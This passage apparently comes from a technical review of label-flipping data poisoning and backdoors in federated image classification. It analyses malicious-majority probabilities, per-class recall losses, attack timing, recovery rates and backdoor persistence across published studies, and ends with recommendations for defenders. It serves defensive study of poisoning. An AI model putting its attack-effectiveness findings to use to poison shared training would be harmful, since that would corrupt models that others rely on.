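| 10 (20%) | 31.1% | 43.1% | 21.0% | 4.8% | 37% |
| 15 (30%) | 15.3% | 37.1% | 32.4% | 15.2% | 72% |
| 20 (40%) | 6.7% | 25.9% | 36.4% | 31.0% | 100% |
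| 25 (50%) | 2.5% | 14.9% | 32.6% | 50.0% | 100% |

When three of the five participants in a round are malicious, about 60% of the dogs in that round's data carry the label "cat". The flipped share for that round is above one half, even if it is far below one half in the system as a whole, and training pushes the model towards calling dogs cats. With five malicious participants, such a round is rare, at 0.48%, but training lasts 200 rounds. The chance of at least one malicious majority is

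$$1 - (1 - 0.00478)^{200} \approx 0.62$$

Three malicious participants would have about a 10% chance of forming a majority of those selected in at least one of the 200 rounds, and ten would be practically certain to do so. On average, ten would have a majority in about 10 rounds and twenty in 62.

A single bad round matters most near the end of training, when honest updates have little time to repair the model. Tolpegin and colleagues compared runs by whether the last round included any malicious participants. For dogs, final recall was 57.5% if it included at least one and 73.1% if it included none. When 10% of participants are malicious, about 42% of final rounds include at least one of them. A gap of 15.6 points in 42% of runs lowers the average by 6.6 points, close to the 7.92 and 6.12 points in the two tables. At this share, chance in the last round could therefore account for most of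 the average loss. The average is also a poor guide to the risk in any single run, since most runs end with little damage and the others with about twice the average or more.

At 40%, malicious majorities cannot be the whole explanation. Recall cannot be negative, so an average of zero over ten runs means that all ten ended at or very near zero. If this required a malicious majority in the final round, the chance of it happening in all ten runs would be $0.31^{10}$, or less than one in 100,000. Rounds in which malicious participants are a minority must therefore also keep recall down. One reason may be that the global model has little opportunity to recover. As the table shows, more than half of all rounds have no malicious participants when there are five in total, but only one round in 15 has none when there are twenty. The rest of the gap presumably comes from other departures from the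 ideal model, such as long local training and ambiguous images.

The size of a round therefore changes what a given malicious share can do. If 40% of a very large population is malicious, a round of 5 participants has a malicious majority 32% of the time, a round of 50 about 6% of the time, and a round of 500 only a few times in a million. Larger rounds remove most of the chance swings that let a minority take over. They do not lower the average malicious share of a round, so they offer no protection when more than half the population is malicious. Systems on phones typically use at least 50 devices per round, so the 2020 results probably overstate how often chance alone would give attackers a majority in those systems.

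### Later results on larger models and uneven data

Several experiments since 2020 found less damage than these figures suggest, although differences in their set-ups could explain much of this. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, benchmarked 15 attacks against 17 defences. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier deeper than the 2020 network, on CIFAR-10, and all participants took part in every round. With IID data, label flipping had an attack success rate of about 12%, whether participants ran one or several local iterations per round. The most successful backdoor in the same test exceeded 70%.

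These percentages are averages over aggregation rules, most of which try to limit or remove malicious updates, so they understate the damage label flipping would do to an undefended system. Everyone also took part in every round, so the malicious participants never became a majority in a round by chance. Zhang and colleagues compared malicious shares of 10%, 20% and 48% only for model poisoning and backdoors, so the benchmark does not show how the damage from label flipping grows with the malicious share.

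Uneven data had no consistent effect in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the success rate of label flipping from 12.2% to 7.4% with one local iteration and from 12.0% to 4.7% with several. On MNIST, it raised the rate from 21.1% to 39.2% with one local iteration but lowered it from 25.5% to 20.6% with several. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect of uneven data on data poisoning remains unclear. The results for circles and donuts may explain why. When classes are spread unevenly, the same number of malicious participants may hold most of the source class or almost none of it, so an experiment that picks them without regard to their data can find a higher or a lower success rate.

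*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) varies the malicious share under label flipping, in a larger system than Tolpegin and colleagues used in 2020. Its data come from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and are split unevenly (non-IID) among 200 participants. With the paper's proposed defence, overall accuracy fell from 42.27% when 10% of participants were malicious to 37.50% when 40% were. Accuracy fell much further with several other defences, in some cases to near 1%, which is no better than guessing. Misclassifying every image in one of the 100 classes would lower accuracy by at most one percentage point, so a fall to 1% suggests either that the attack flipped many classes or that the defences broke down on uneven data. Either way, these results measure general damage and cannot be compared directly with the single-class recall in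 Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments.

The damage done by a fixed share of malicious participants can depend greatly on how the data is distributed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, had 5 of 20 participants relabel the digit 5 as 8 in MNIST, and tested four aggregation rules intended to resist malicious updates. With IID data, the model still recognised between 53% and 60% of the 5s, compared with 60% under plain averaging without an attack. They then gave each participant a dataset in which 90% of the images came from some of the digits. With the same share of malicious participants, the model recognised between 0% and 2% of the 5s.

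The attack probably didn't cause all of this loss. Recognition of 9s, which nobody had relabelled, also fell to 0% under three of the four rules. Li and colleagues explain that rules which discard unusual updates can also discard those of honest participants who hold a rare class. A class that few participants hold can therefore be harmed in two ways. It takes fewer malicious participants to flip most of its examples, and a defence may reject the honest updates that would counteract the false labels.

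## Why the damage falls on chosen classes

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, recall on 9s fell even though nobody had relabelled any 9s. This doesn't fit the usual description of label flipping as a targeted attack. *Demystifying Data Poisoning Attacks in Distributed Learning as a Service* (Wei, Chow and colleagues, 2024), for example, defines the aim as a global model that misclassifies only inputs from one victim class. Such an attack should greatly reduce recall on that class and leave it almost unchanged on the others.

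### Results for individual classes

Tolpegin and colleagues measured both effects when 10% of participants were malicious. The table gives the average change in recall in percentage points. The last column gives the change in overall accuracy, calculated from the other three columns.

| Source → target | Source recall | Target recall | Other eight classes together | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
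| Airplane → bird | −6.28 | +1.58 | +0.34 | −0.44 |
| Automobile → truck | −6.22 | +2.28 | +0.16 | −0.38 |
| Dog → cat | −6.12 | +3.00 | +0.17 | −0.30 |
| Trouser → dress | −2.23 | +0.25 | +0.01 | −0.20 |
| Coat → shirt | −9.96 | +2.40 | +0.09 | −0.75 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | −8.87 | +2.59 | +0.20 | −0.61 |

For every pair, the source class lost at least 18 times as much recall as the eight uninvolved classes gained in total. The figure for those eight classes is a sum, so a three-point loss in one class and a three-point gain in another would cancel out. It is good evidence that the uninvolved classes did not suffer on average, but weaker evidence that no single class did.

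Recall on the target class rose. The paper's text calls these changes losses, but its table shows gains, which the attack should produce. Even a model trained without flipped labels mistakes some cats for dogs. Labelling dogs as cats lowers the dog score relative to the cat score on all images, which corrects some of these mistakes. In both datasets, recall on the target class rose most for the pair of classes that the model trained without flipped labels confused most often, and least for the pair it confused least often.

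In their chapter on data poisoning and leakage, Wei and colleagues report much larger losses on the source class. They attacked two classes in each of three datasets: Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of photographs of well-known people.

| Source class | Score without attack | 5% malicious | 10% malicious | Other classes, without attack → 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle boot | 97.0 | 82.2 | 44.9 | 88.4 → 88.3 |
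| Shirt | 92.5 | 76.0 | 51.6 | 88.9 → 88.8 |
| Truck | 88.1 | 75.6 | 50.3 | 72.6 → 72.7 |
| Cat | 78.4 | 66.5 | 40.3 | 73.8 → 73.8 |
| Jennifer Aniston | 68.7 | 59.1 | 46.8 | 69.6 → 69.6 |
| Tiger Woods | 70.6 | 62.3 | 51.1 | 69.4 → 69.3 |

The scores are micro-F1, which combines precision and recall, but they behave like recall. With 10% of participants malicious, the model misclassified about 520 more ankle boots per 1,000, giving each the label of another class. Counting these false positives would have lowered the score for the other classes from 88.4 to about 86, but it dropped by only 0.1. The score evidently measures how many images of those classes the model recognises, so the table can't be used to tell how unreliable the target label became.

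With 10% of participants malicious, the source classes lost 20 to 52 points, compared with 2 to 16 points in the 2020 experiments. The losses are not directly comparable, because Wei and colleagues do not state when the attack behind these scores took place, which target class it used, or how likely a selected participant was to be malicious. In a separate experiment on timing, also with 10% of participants malicious, they set that probability at 60% to 90%. If they used similar values here, malicious participants outnumbered honest ones in most rounds, which could by itself explain the larger losses.

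The studies agree that the uninvolved classes barely change, but they disagree on whether the target class gains. In the 2020 experiment on dogs and cats, gains in other classes offset about half of the loss on dogs. If the same had happened when Wei and colleagues attacked cats, the average for the other nine classes would have risen by about two points, but it did not rise at all. If the model rarely confused the target class with cats, that would explain part of the difference, because there would be few mistakes to correct.

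### Why the other classes escape

Malicious participants mislabel their airplanes but label their ships correctly. If the attack makes the model worse at recognising ships as a side effect, every participant that holds ships, honest or malicious, sends an update that corrects the error. Honest participants also send updates that correct errors on airplanes, but the malicious participants' updates undo those corrections.

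The protection is incomplete because some parameters affect all images, such as the constant that the output layer adds to each class's score. Training raises a class's constant when its label occurs more often than the model predicts. If ten classes are equally common and malicious participants relabel a tenth of the airplanes as birds, the share of images labelled "bird" rises from 10% to 11%. This slightly raises the bird score on every image, including images of ships. The change matters only for the few ships that the model nearly classified as birds, and the updates from all participants with ships counteract it.

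The argument assumes that most participants hold some of every class. Jebreel and colleagues studied an extreme case in which each of 100 participants held images of only one MNIST digit. Ten held 7s, and four of those ten relabelled their 7s as 1s. These four attackers were only 4% of participants but flipped about 40% of the 7s, assuming all participants held equal amounts of data. In such a system, even an honest participant's update lowers the scores of the nine digits missing from its data. The model keeps recognising a digit only because of updates from the participants who hold it, so accuracy on any digit can fall if the server ignores those updates.

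### What overall accuracy conceals

If a test set contains equally many images of each of $C$ classes, overall accuracy $A$ is the average of the class recalls $R_c$. A change in accuracy is therefore the sum of the changes in recall divided by the number of classes:

$$\Delta A = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Delta R_c$$

This identity helps to interpret the most severe result from 2020, in which 40% of participants were malicious. Recall for dogs fell by 69.2 points and accuracy by 3.9. Over ten classes, this loss of accuracy means that the changes in recall add up to −39 points. The other nine classes must therefore have gained about 30 points between them:

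$$-39 \approx -69.2 + 30.2$$

The attacked model classified 692 fewer dog images correctly and about 300 more images of other classes. Most of the gain was probably cats that the honest model had mistaken for dogs. But 300 is a net figure, so accuracy on cats could have risen by 40 percentage points while other classes lost 10 in total. Tolpegin and colleagues reported separate changes for the uninvolved classes only where 10% of participants were malicious, so their claim that those classes escape harm is untested at the shares that do the most damage.

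The gain on other classes also makes accuracy a worse warning signal. Accuracy fell by 3.9 points, but it would have fallen by 6.9 if dogs had been the only class to change. Tolpegin and colleagues write that changes in accuracy closely follow changes in source recall. The two do fall together, but the size of the fall in accuracy also depends on the other classes. In the first table, at a malicious share of 10%, dogs and airplanes lost almost the same recall, but accuracy fell by a third less in the attack on dogs, because cats gained more than birds did.

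With more classes, an attack on one class barely changes overall accuracy. If one class out of 100 loses 70 points of recall and nothing else changes, accuracy falls by 0.7 points. On a test set of 10,000 images, an accuracy of about 78% has a standard error of 0.4 points, so a drop of this size could easily be chance. A recall of 70% measured on the 100 test images of the attacked class has a standard error of 4.6 points. A loss of 70 points would be unmistakable, but a loss of 6 points, typical of the 2020 attacks with 10% of participants malicious, could be chance. Detecting small attacks on particular classes therefore requires many test images of each class.

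Real classes are rarely equal in size. If $\pi_c$ is the share of test examples that belong to class $c$, then

$$\Delta A = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\pi_c\,\Delta R_c$$

If one scan in 200 shows a certain disease, a model that misses every case loses at most half a percentage point of accuracy. Averaging recall equally across classes gives rare classes more influence, but still divides the loss in one class by the number of classes. The largest drop in any single class's recall, compared with an earlier or unpoisoned model, reveals the attack. The comparison is necessary because unpoisoned models also do poorly on some classes, such as the 5s in the MNIST experiments by Li and colleagues.

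Recall shows which class the attack damaged, but not which label its images receive instead. A full table of true classes against predicted ones shows both, as well as the loss of precision for the target label. Tolpegin and colleagues report how many source images an honest model labels as the target class, but not how many a poisoned model does. Their results show that the poisoned model could no longer recognise dogs. We can plausibly infer that it labelled them as cats, partly because recall for cats rose.

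All of these measures require labelled test images. With unlabelled images, a server can still count how often the model predicts each class. A model that recognises no dogs presumably predicts "dog" very rarely, even if dogs are common among the images. A drop in "dog" predictions is only a warning sign, because the images may also contain fewer dogs than before.

### Whether similar classes are easier to attack

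If a model already mistakes many dogs for cats, it might seem easy to make it mistake the rest. The ideal model described earlier, which learns how often each label occurs among similar images, gives this idea some support. It misclassifies ambiguous images first, and pairs of classes that a model often confuses should have more of these images.

Tolpegin and colleagues concluded that flipping labels between two classes does not necessarily do more damage when the honest model already confuses them often. They tested three pairs of CIFAR-10 classes at seven shares of malicious participants. The honest model confused dogs with cats far more often than airplanes with birds, but airplanes lost the most recall at four of the seven shares and dogs at only two.

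This count is weaker evidence than it appears. At malicious shares of 40% and 50%, airplanes lost slightly more percentage points of recall than dogs only because dogs had no recall left to lose. At 2% the difference was small, and at 10% only one of the paper's two tables shows a clear difference. The table below restates the results as the percentage of its original recall that each class lost. The original recall of dogs and coats can be calculated from the published figures. For the other four classes, it is approximated from runs with no malicious participants in the last round.

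| Source → target | Confused without attack, per 1,000 | Original recall | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 16 | 82% | 12 | 17 | 59 | 89 | 86 |
| Automobile → truck | 56 | 89% | 7 | 17 | 41 | 55 | 61 |
| Dog → cat | 200 | 69% | 11 | 37 | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| Trouser → dress | 18 | 96% | 2 | 3 | 42 | 47 | 44 |
| Coat → shirt | 51 | 87% | 18 | 34 | 33 | 43 | 68 |
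| Shirt → T-shirt | 118 | 73% | 10 | 13 | 27 | 53 | 59 |

Measured this way, dogs lost the most of the three CIFAR-10 classes at every share of 20% or more, as expected. However, automobiles lost less than airplanes at most shares, even though the honest model confused them with their target class more often. In Fashion-MNIST, each of the three pairs was the worst affected at some share. Existing confusion may therefore contribute to a class's vulnerability but does not determine it.

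Results for trousers and airplanes suggest that the damage to a class may depend more on how often the model misclassifies it overall than on how often the model mistakes it for the attack's target. Models trained without malicious participants rarely mistook either class for its target. They misclassified only about 40 of 1,000 trousers but about 175 of 1,000 airplanes, mostly as something other than birds. Under attack, trousers lost almost no recall until 30% of participants were malicious, while airplanes lost about an eighth of theirs at 10%. Two classes are too few to establish the pattern.

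Three pairs per dataset are too few to show how strong a tendency is, though they can disprove a strict rule. Ten classes form 90 ordered pairs, and even if confusion had no effect, three pairs would line up in the predicted order one time in six. Each pair also has a different source class, so the effect of that class's difficulty can't be separated from the effect of its similarity to the target. A better test would keep the source class fixed and vary the target, for instance by relabelling dogs as cats in some runs and as ships in others.

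Later experiments do not settle the question. Li and colleagues attacked the pair of digits they considered most vulnerable, because their model recognised 5s least accurately and often mistook them for 8s. The attack did little damage with IID data, but this may be because the aggregation rules were strong, not because the pair was hard to attack. Wei and colleagues found that their attack damaged shirts slightly more than ankle boots when 5% of participants were malicious, but damaged ankle boots considerably more than shirts at 10%. The ranking of classes by vulnerability can therefore change with the share of malicious participants.

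### Several source classes and errors in a third class

An attacker can target more than one pair of classes. It could relabel all other classes as birds, or permute the labels so that ships become birds, automobiles become trucks, and every other class also gets a false label. To see how these attacks differ in the ideal model, suppose that 55% of the honestly labelled images that look like a certain blurred photograph are ships and 45% are automobiles. The table shows what the model learns about this photograph if 40% of the examples in each affected class are mislabelled.

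| Attack | Ship | Automobile | Bird | Truck | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | Ship |
| Ships become birds | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0 | Automobile |
| All other classes become birds | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0 | Bird |
| All labels permuted | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.18 | Ship |

When only ship images are mislabelled, the model classifies ships as "automobile", which is neither the true class nor the attacker's target. The flipped labels lower the score for "ship" enough that the model predicts the class with the next-highest score. The attack success rate does not count these errors.

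Relabelling images from every other class as birds has the strongest effect on this photograph, because the false labels from ships and automobiles add up. With ten equally common classes, relabelling a tenth of the images in each of the other nine also raises the share of images labelled "bird" to 19%, compared with 11% when only a tenth of the airplanes are relabelled. The bird score therefore rises much more on every image. This attack has no bystander classes, and its effect is easy to notice because the model answers "bird" far too often.

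A permutation leaves each label as common as before, so counting the model's answers may reveal nothing. The false labels are also scattered, and the model in this example still gives the right answer. But the damage adds up across all classes. In the 2020 experiments with 10% of participants malicious, the average attack on a CIFAR-10 pair lowered the sum of all recalls by 3.7 points, and accuracy by a tenth of that. Ten such attacks at once would lower accuracy by 3.7 points if their effects added, which Tolpegin and colleagues did not test. Permuting all labels is therefore closer to an untargeted attack, and ordinary accuracy becomes a useful measure of it. A permutation also removes the outputs on which honest and malicious participants agree.

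An experiment by Li and colleagues shows why accuracy does not reliably indicate how many classes an attacker has flipped. On uneven Fashion-MNIST data, they relabelled either one class (sandals) or two classes (T-shirts and trousers) as bags. Across five defences and two degrees of unevenness, accuracy was higher with two flipped classes in eight of the ten comparisons. Under one defence, it was 72.67% with two and 65.07% with one. The attacks used different source classes, and the malicious participants may have held different amounts of them, so the result does not mean that flipping more classes does less harm.

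The same team's MNIST experiment with four aggregation rules shows damage outside the source class most clearly. Krum keeps the single update closest to the others, the median takes the middle value of each parameter, and the trimmed mean discards extreme values before averaging. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that resemble one the server computes from its own clean data. The table shows recall under attack, first with IID data and then with uneven data.

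| Rule | 5s (source) | 8s (target) | 9s (uninvolved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 56% → 0% | 78% → 0% | 83% → 0% |
| Median | 60% → 2% | 79% → 0% | 93% → 0% |
| Trimmed mean | 57% → 0% | 81% → 24% | 83% → 0% |
| FLTrust | 53% → 0% | 81% → 0% | 93% → 77% |

Under Krum, the 5s account for only about a quarter of the recall that these three digits lost. The model also stopped recognising 8s, the target class, which normally gains from the attack. Such a model is unlikely to be labelling 5s as 8s, so the attack probably did not work as intended. More likely, the aggregation rules sidelined honest participants who held these digits. Li and colleagues compared the results with those on IID data, not with an unattacked run on the same uneven data, so it is unknown how much of the loss the flipped labels caused.

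## When the poisoning happens and how long it lasts

Recall on an attacked class can change greatly from one round to the next, so the effect of an attack depends on its timing. *Persistence* is the number of rounds the damage lasts after poisoned updates stop arriving. *Damage at release* is the damage present in the version of the model that people use. An attack whose effects disappear within two rounds can still ruin a model released straight after it, while effects that last 50 rounds do no harm to a model released 100 rounds after the attack. Many experiments continue the attack until the last round, so they measure damage at release but reveal little about persistence.

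### Poisoning before and after round 75

Tolpegin and colleagues split their 200 rounds of training at round 75, when the accuracy of both models was already improving more slowly. In some runs, malicious participants were available only before that round. Recall on the source class dropped during the attack, then recovered quickly and ended at about the same level as without an attack. A few CIFAR-10 runs took 50 to 100 rounds longer than usual to converge. They still recovered fully because 125 honest rounds remained, but they might not have if training had stopped at round 100.

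In other runs, malicious participants were available only from round 75 on. Recall dropped sharply in rounds with many malicious participants and returned to normal once the server selected fewer of them, sometimes as early as the next round. The final result therefore depended heavily on who took part in the last round. The table compares final recall, in percent, between runs with at least one malicious participant in the last round and runs with none.

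| Source → target | Malicious participant in last round | Honest last round | Difference | Difference × 0.42 | Average loss reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 73.90 | 82.45 | 8.55 | 3.6 | 6.28 |
| Automobile → truck | 77.30 | 89.40 | 12.10 | 5.1 | 6.22 |
| Dog → cat | 57.50 | 73.10 | 15.60 | 6.6 | 6.12 |
| Trouser → dress | 84.32 | 96.25 | 11.93 | 5.0 | 2.23 |
| Coat → shirt | 51.50 | 89.60 | 38.10 | 16.0 | 9.96 |
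| Shirt → T-shirt | 49.80 | 73.15 | 23.35 | 9.8 | 8.87 |

The difference averages 12.08 points on CIFAR-10 and 24.46 on Fashion-MNIST. The fifth column, which Tolpegin and colleagues did not calculate, extends the earlier estimate for dogs to all six pairs. It shows the average loss if only the last round mattered, given a 42% chance that this round includes a malicious participant. The result is about 5 points for CIFAR-10, close to the separately reported average of about 6, and about 10 points for Fashion-MNIST, compared with a reported 7. The estimates for single pairs are less accurate, as expected with ten runs per setting.

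Runs in which only honest participants took part in the last round show no sign of lasting damage. Recall for dogs was 73.1% in these runs, compared with about 69% in a model trained without any attack. For coats, it was 89.6%, compared with about 87%.

Tolpegin and colleagues also compared consecutive rounds. When a round included three or four more malicious participants than the previous one, recall on the source class fell by as much as 40 to 60 points. When it included three or four fewer, recall rose by similar amounts, so a single round could undo most of the damage.

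### A simple model of recovery

Wei and colleagues found slower recovery. They also trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds, and attacked the automobile class. When malicious participants poisoned only the first 120 rounds, the remaining honest rounds repaired the damage. When they poisoned the last 60, the final model had lower recall on automobiles. Both results match the earlier ones, but Wei and colleagues describe the repairing power of honest participants as "not very strong" and report that the effects could last for 30 to 50 rounds.

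A simple model shows how both results can hold. Let $G_0$ be the gap in recall between the poisoned model and an honest one when the poisoning stops, and suppose that each honest round leaves a fraction $\rho$ of the gap. After $n$ honest rounds, the gap is

$$G_n = \rho^n G_0$$

The table follows a gap of 40 points at two rates of recovery.

| Honest rounds since the attack | Gap halves each round | Gap shrinks by 10% each round |
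|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 36 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 23.6 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 13.9 |
| 20 | less than 0.01 | 4.9 |
| 33 | less than 0.01 | 1.24 |

Honest participants repair the damage in both systems, but the first recovers in five rounds and the second takes 33. If "lasting 30 to 50 rounds" means that a 40-point gap takes that long to shrink to 1.25 points, the gap in Wei and colleagues' experiments shrank by 7% to 11% per round.

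The same model gives an estimate of the recovery rate in the 2020 experiments. Suppose that a round with malicious participants adds $J$ points to the gap and that such rounds occur with probability $q$. The average gap $L$ then settles where each round's repair balances its new damage:

$$L = \rho L + qJ, \qquad L = \frac{qJ}{1-\rho}$$

For CIFAR-10, $qJ$ is about 5.1 points. The average loss $L$ is 6.2 points in one of the two published tables and 8.1 in the other, which gives a $\rho$ of 0.18 or 0.37. Each round would therefore remove about 60% to 80% of the existing damage. For Fashion-MNIST, $qJ$ exceeds $L$, so no positive value of $\rho$ fits. The estimate is therefore only a rough indication that recovery was fast.

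### Why recovery speeds differ

Damage also built up more slowly in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. They report that poisoning usually took several rounds to have an effect and that an attack launched too late achieved little, whereas in the 2020 experiments a single round could lower recall by tens of points. Their global model may have changed less in each round, which would slow both poisoning and repair. A lower learning rate (the size of each training step), fewer local steps or more participants per round could each cause this. In systems that lower the learning rate over time, the same damage would take more rounds to repair late in training than early on.

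The intensity of the attack could also matter. Wei and colleagues set the probability that a selected participant was malicious at 60% to 90%, far above the average of 10% in most of the 2020 runs. In the ideal model of training, with a fraction $b$ of source-class labels flipped, the source score exceeds the target score by

$$o_s - o_t = \log\frac{1-b}{b}$$

With 10% of labels flipped, the correct label's score is 2.2 higher than the false label's. With 60% flipped it is 0.4 lower, and with 90% flipped it is 2.2 lower. The model gives the wrong answer at both 60% and 90%, so recall is equally bad, but honest participants have to shift the scores much further to undo the heavier attack.

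Intensity probably does not explain the whole disagreement, though. In the large swings between consecutive rounds in 2020, the number of malicious participants in a group of five changed by up to four. If 5 of 50 participants are malicious and selection is random, only about one round in 9,400 includes four or more of them. Most of these swings must therefore come from runs where malicious participants were more numerous or available more often, and recall in those runs still recovered within a round.

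Recovery also depends on whether honest participants have examples of the damaged class. Suppose only two of 50 honest participants have airplane images and the server selects five participants per round. In 81% of rounds, neither of the two is selected. If the gap halves each time at least one of them takes part, five halvings take 26 rounds on average instead of five. The other rounds may widen the gap, because training on images of other classes lowers the airplane score slightly. If the malicious participants held all the airplane images, excluding them would stop the poisoning but leave no data for repairing the damage.

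Honest participants' gradients are small late in training, but they become large again once the model mistakes airplanes for birds, so their small size explains less of why the damage lasts than one might expect. The gradients then shrink as the model regains confidence, so confidence takes longer to recover than recall does. A system that acts only on confident predictions may therefore still perform badly after recall has returned to normal.

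### Whether late poisoning is worse in itself

Late attacks do more damage to the final model than early ones, but this does not necessarily mean that a model is more vulnerable late in training. In the 2020 comparison, the early attack lasted about 75 rounds and was followed by 125 honest rounds that could repair the damage, while the late attack lasted about 125 rounds and was followed by none. A fair test would use attacks of equal length, each followed by the same number of honest rounds.

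Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, come closer to this by comparing attacks of equal length. They trained eight types of model on MNIST for ten rounds, with 25% of participants malicious. The malicious participants raised labels by one, so a 3 became a 4 and a 9 became a 0. They did this in every round, in three middle rounds, or in the last three. The table shows the final overall accuracy in percent.

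| Model | No attack | Every round | Middle three | Last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.8 | 61.9 | 85.3 | 74.5 |
| Support vector classifier | 90.0 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 87.1 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 94.6 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| Convolutional network | 94.5 | 88.1 | 93.9 | 75.6 |
| Recurrent network | 92.0 | 91.6 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with longer memory) | 97.2 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 96.6 |
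| Random forest | 77.7 | 72.4 | 70.1 | 65.7 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 85.3 | 79.8 | 84.4 | 74.0 |

Seven of the eight models lost less than two points when the poisoning happened in the middle of training, so about three rounds without poisoning were enough to repair most of the damage. Random forests lost almost eight points because the server collects decision trees from all participants instead of averaging parameters. Later rounds add trees without changing the old ones, so trees trained on false labels stay in the model and continue to vote on predictions.

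The convolutional network lost 18.9 points when only the last three rounds were poisoned, about three times the 6.4 points it lost when all ten were. This might be because a sudden attack on a confident model produces large flipped gradients and meets little initial resistance. With logistic regression, however, poisoning all ten rounds did more damage, and Mapakshi and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between repeated runs. They also did not test attacks confined to the first few rounds, so their conclusion that models recover from earlier attacks rests on attacks in the middle rounds.

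The same paper also reports a model poisoning attack, in which malicious participants sent greatly magnified changes that pulled the global model towards an untrained one. When they did this only in the middle rounds, the convolutional network finished with an accuracy of 11.5%, about the same as guessing. Honest participants could repair the effects of three rounds of flipped labels in the time available, but not the effects of the much larger parameter changes.

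Early damage can be permanent in some kinds of training. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained networks on blurred CIFAR-10 images, then on sharp ones for another 160 passes through the data. If the blurred phase lasted longer than about 40 to 60 passes, the network never caught up with those trained only on sharp images, and its final error was up to three times as high. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) replicated the effect on ResNet-18 and found that training first on only 1,000 images also lowered final accuracy, even after 160 further passes through the full dataset.

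False labels did not have this effect. When Achille and colleagues randomly permuted the class labels in the first phase, the network quickly returned to its normal accuracy once they corrected the labels. Blurring removes the fine detail that the early layers need to learn, whereas a permutation leaves the images intact and mainly requires the last layer to change. This supports the finding that federated models recover from early label flipping, but the experiment was not federated and gave the network 160 passes over the data to recover. In the 2020 experiments, each round covered about a tenth of the data, so the 125 rounds after an early attack amounted to only about 12 passes.

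The second reservation is that a permutation keeps all classes distinct. If nearly everyone labels dogs as cats, the labels do little to teach the network features that separate the two, and it may have to learn them from scratch after the attack. If malicious participants are a minority, honest labels still teach those features. Early poisoning is therefore more likely to cause lasting damage when malicious participants hold most of a class's examples.

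Recent work studies the timing of poisoning as a separate variable but has not settled how it affects label flipping. *When to Intervene?* (2026) keeps the method of poisoning fixed and varies when malicious participants apply it. It studies federated reinforcement learning, in which participants train a model by trial and error, and considers timing within a participant's sequence of actions as well as between rounds.

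Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, tested their defence against two label-flipping schedules, with 40% of participants malicious. One attack started halfway through training, and the other poisoned one round in every 15. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost the same under both, at about 72.6% with IID data and 70.6% with non-IID data. They report no undefended runs with these schedules, so the effect of the defence cannot be separated from natural recovery. In the decay model, a 40-point gap that halves each round would almost disappear over the 14 honest rounds between poisoned ones, but a gap that shrinks by 10% each round would still be about 9 points.

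### Why a backdoor may last longer

A model that misclassifies airplanes as birds makes errors on honest participants' data, and every honest participant with airplane images sends an update that corrects those errors. A backdoor triggered by a small mark causes no errors on their data, because none of their images contain the mark. Their updates can weaken the backdoor only if they happen to change parameters it depends on.

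Wei and colleagues attribute the repair of early poisoning to *catastrophic forgetting*, a network's tendency to lose its ability to do one task when it trains on another. The term fits backdoors well but is incomplete for flipped labels, because honest participants train the model on the same kind of image with the opposite label.

Honest participants' data can correct some backdoors. If a model labels green cars as birds, any honest participant with a correctly labelled green car trains it against that error. Researchers generally find that backdoors resembling honest data disappear sooner than those with unusual triggers, which supports this explanation. They also find that backdoors planted late in training tend to outlast early ones. By then, honest participants agree on the general patterns, and the remaining differences between their updates largely cancel out in the average, so the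 parameters that encode the backdoor change little.

Studies of backdoor durability show a wide range of lifespans:

| Study | When the attack took place | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *Neurotoxin* (2022) | In every round for a limited period | An ordinary backdoor lasted 17 rounds and one designed for durability lasted 70 |
| *SPA* (2025) | Rounds 2,000 to 2,100 | A backdoor kept a success rate above 90% for more than 900 rounds |
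| *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) | The first 400 rounds | Two older types of backdoor declined gradually, while the paper's own remained effective |

These lifespans do not prove that backdoors generally outlast flipped labels. The ordinary backdoor in *Neurotoxin* disappeared after 17 rounds, sooner than the 30 to 50 rounds that Wei and colleagues report for flipped labels. The most durable backdoors come from papers that set out to make them last. The studies also use different models, datasets and definitions of survival. A direct test would plant a backdoor and flip one class's labels in the same system, then count the honest rounds until each effect disappeared.

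Other results also fit the idea that honest rounds gradually erase a backdoor. When the attacker in *Neurotoxin* took part only every other round, the two lifespans fell from 17 to 11 rounds and from 70 to 51. An attack also needs time to take effect. In *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025), poisoning began at different points between rounds 1 and 450 and continued to the end. The backdoor was less successful when poisoning began very late, probably because too few rounds remained. This result concerns how fast damage builds up rather than how long it lasts, but it agrees with Wei and colleagues' observation that a label-flipping attack can start too late.

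The decay model may not suit backdoors. *STAIN-FL* (2026) measured how long a backdoor's success rate took to fall below 25% and how much it fluctuated after the attack. The decline was not linear, and the rate could level off while the backdoor was still active. The paper concludes that honest aggregation alone cannot remove such backdoors. A model could therefore recover its class recall after an attack and still contain a backdoor planted by the same participants.

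### Consequences for defenders

An operator can end training with several rounds restricted to participants it has reason to trust. The number of rounds needed to reduce a gap from $G_0$ to a tolerable level $\varepsilon$ is

$$n = \frac{\log(G_0/\varepsilon)}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

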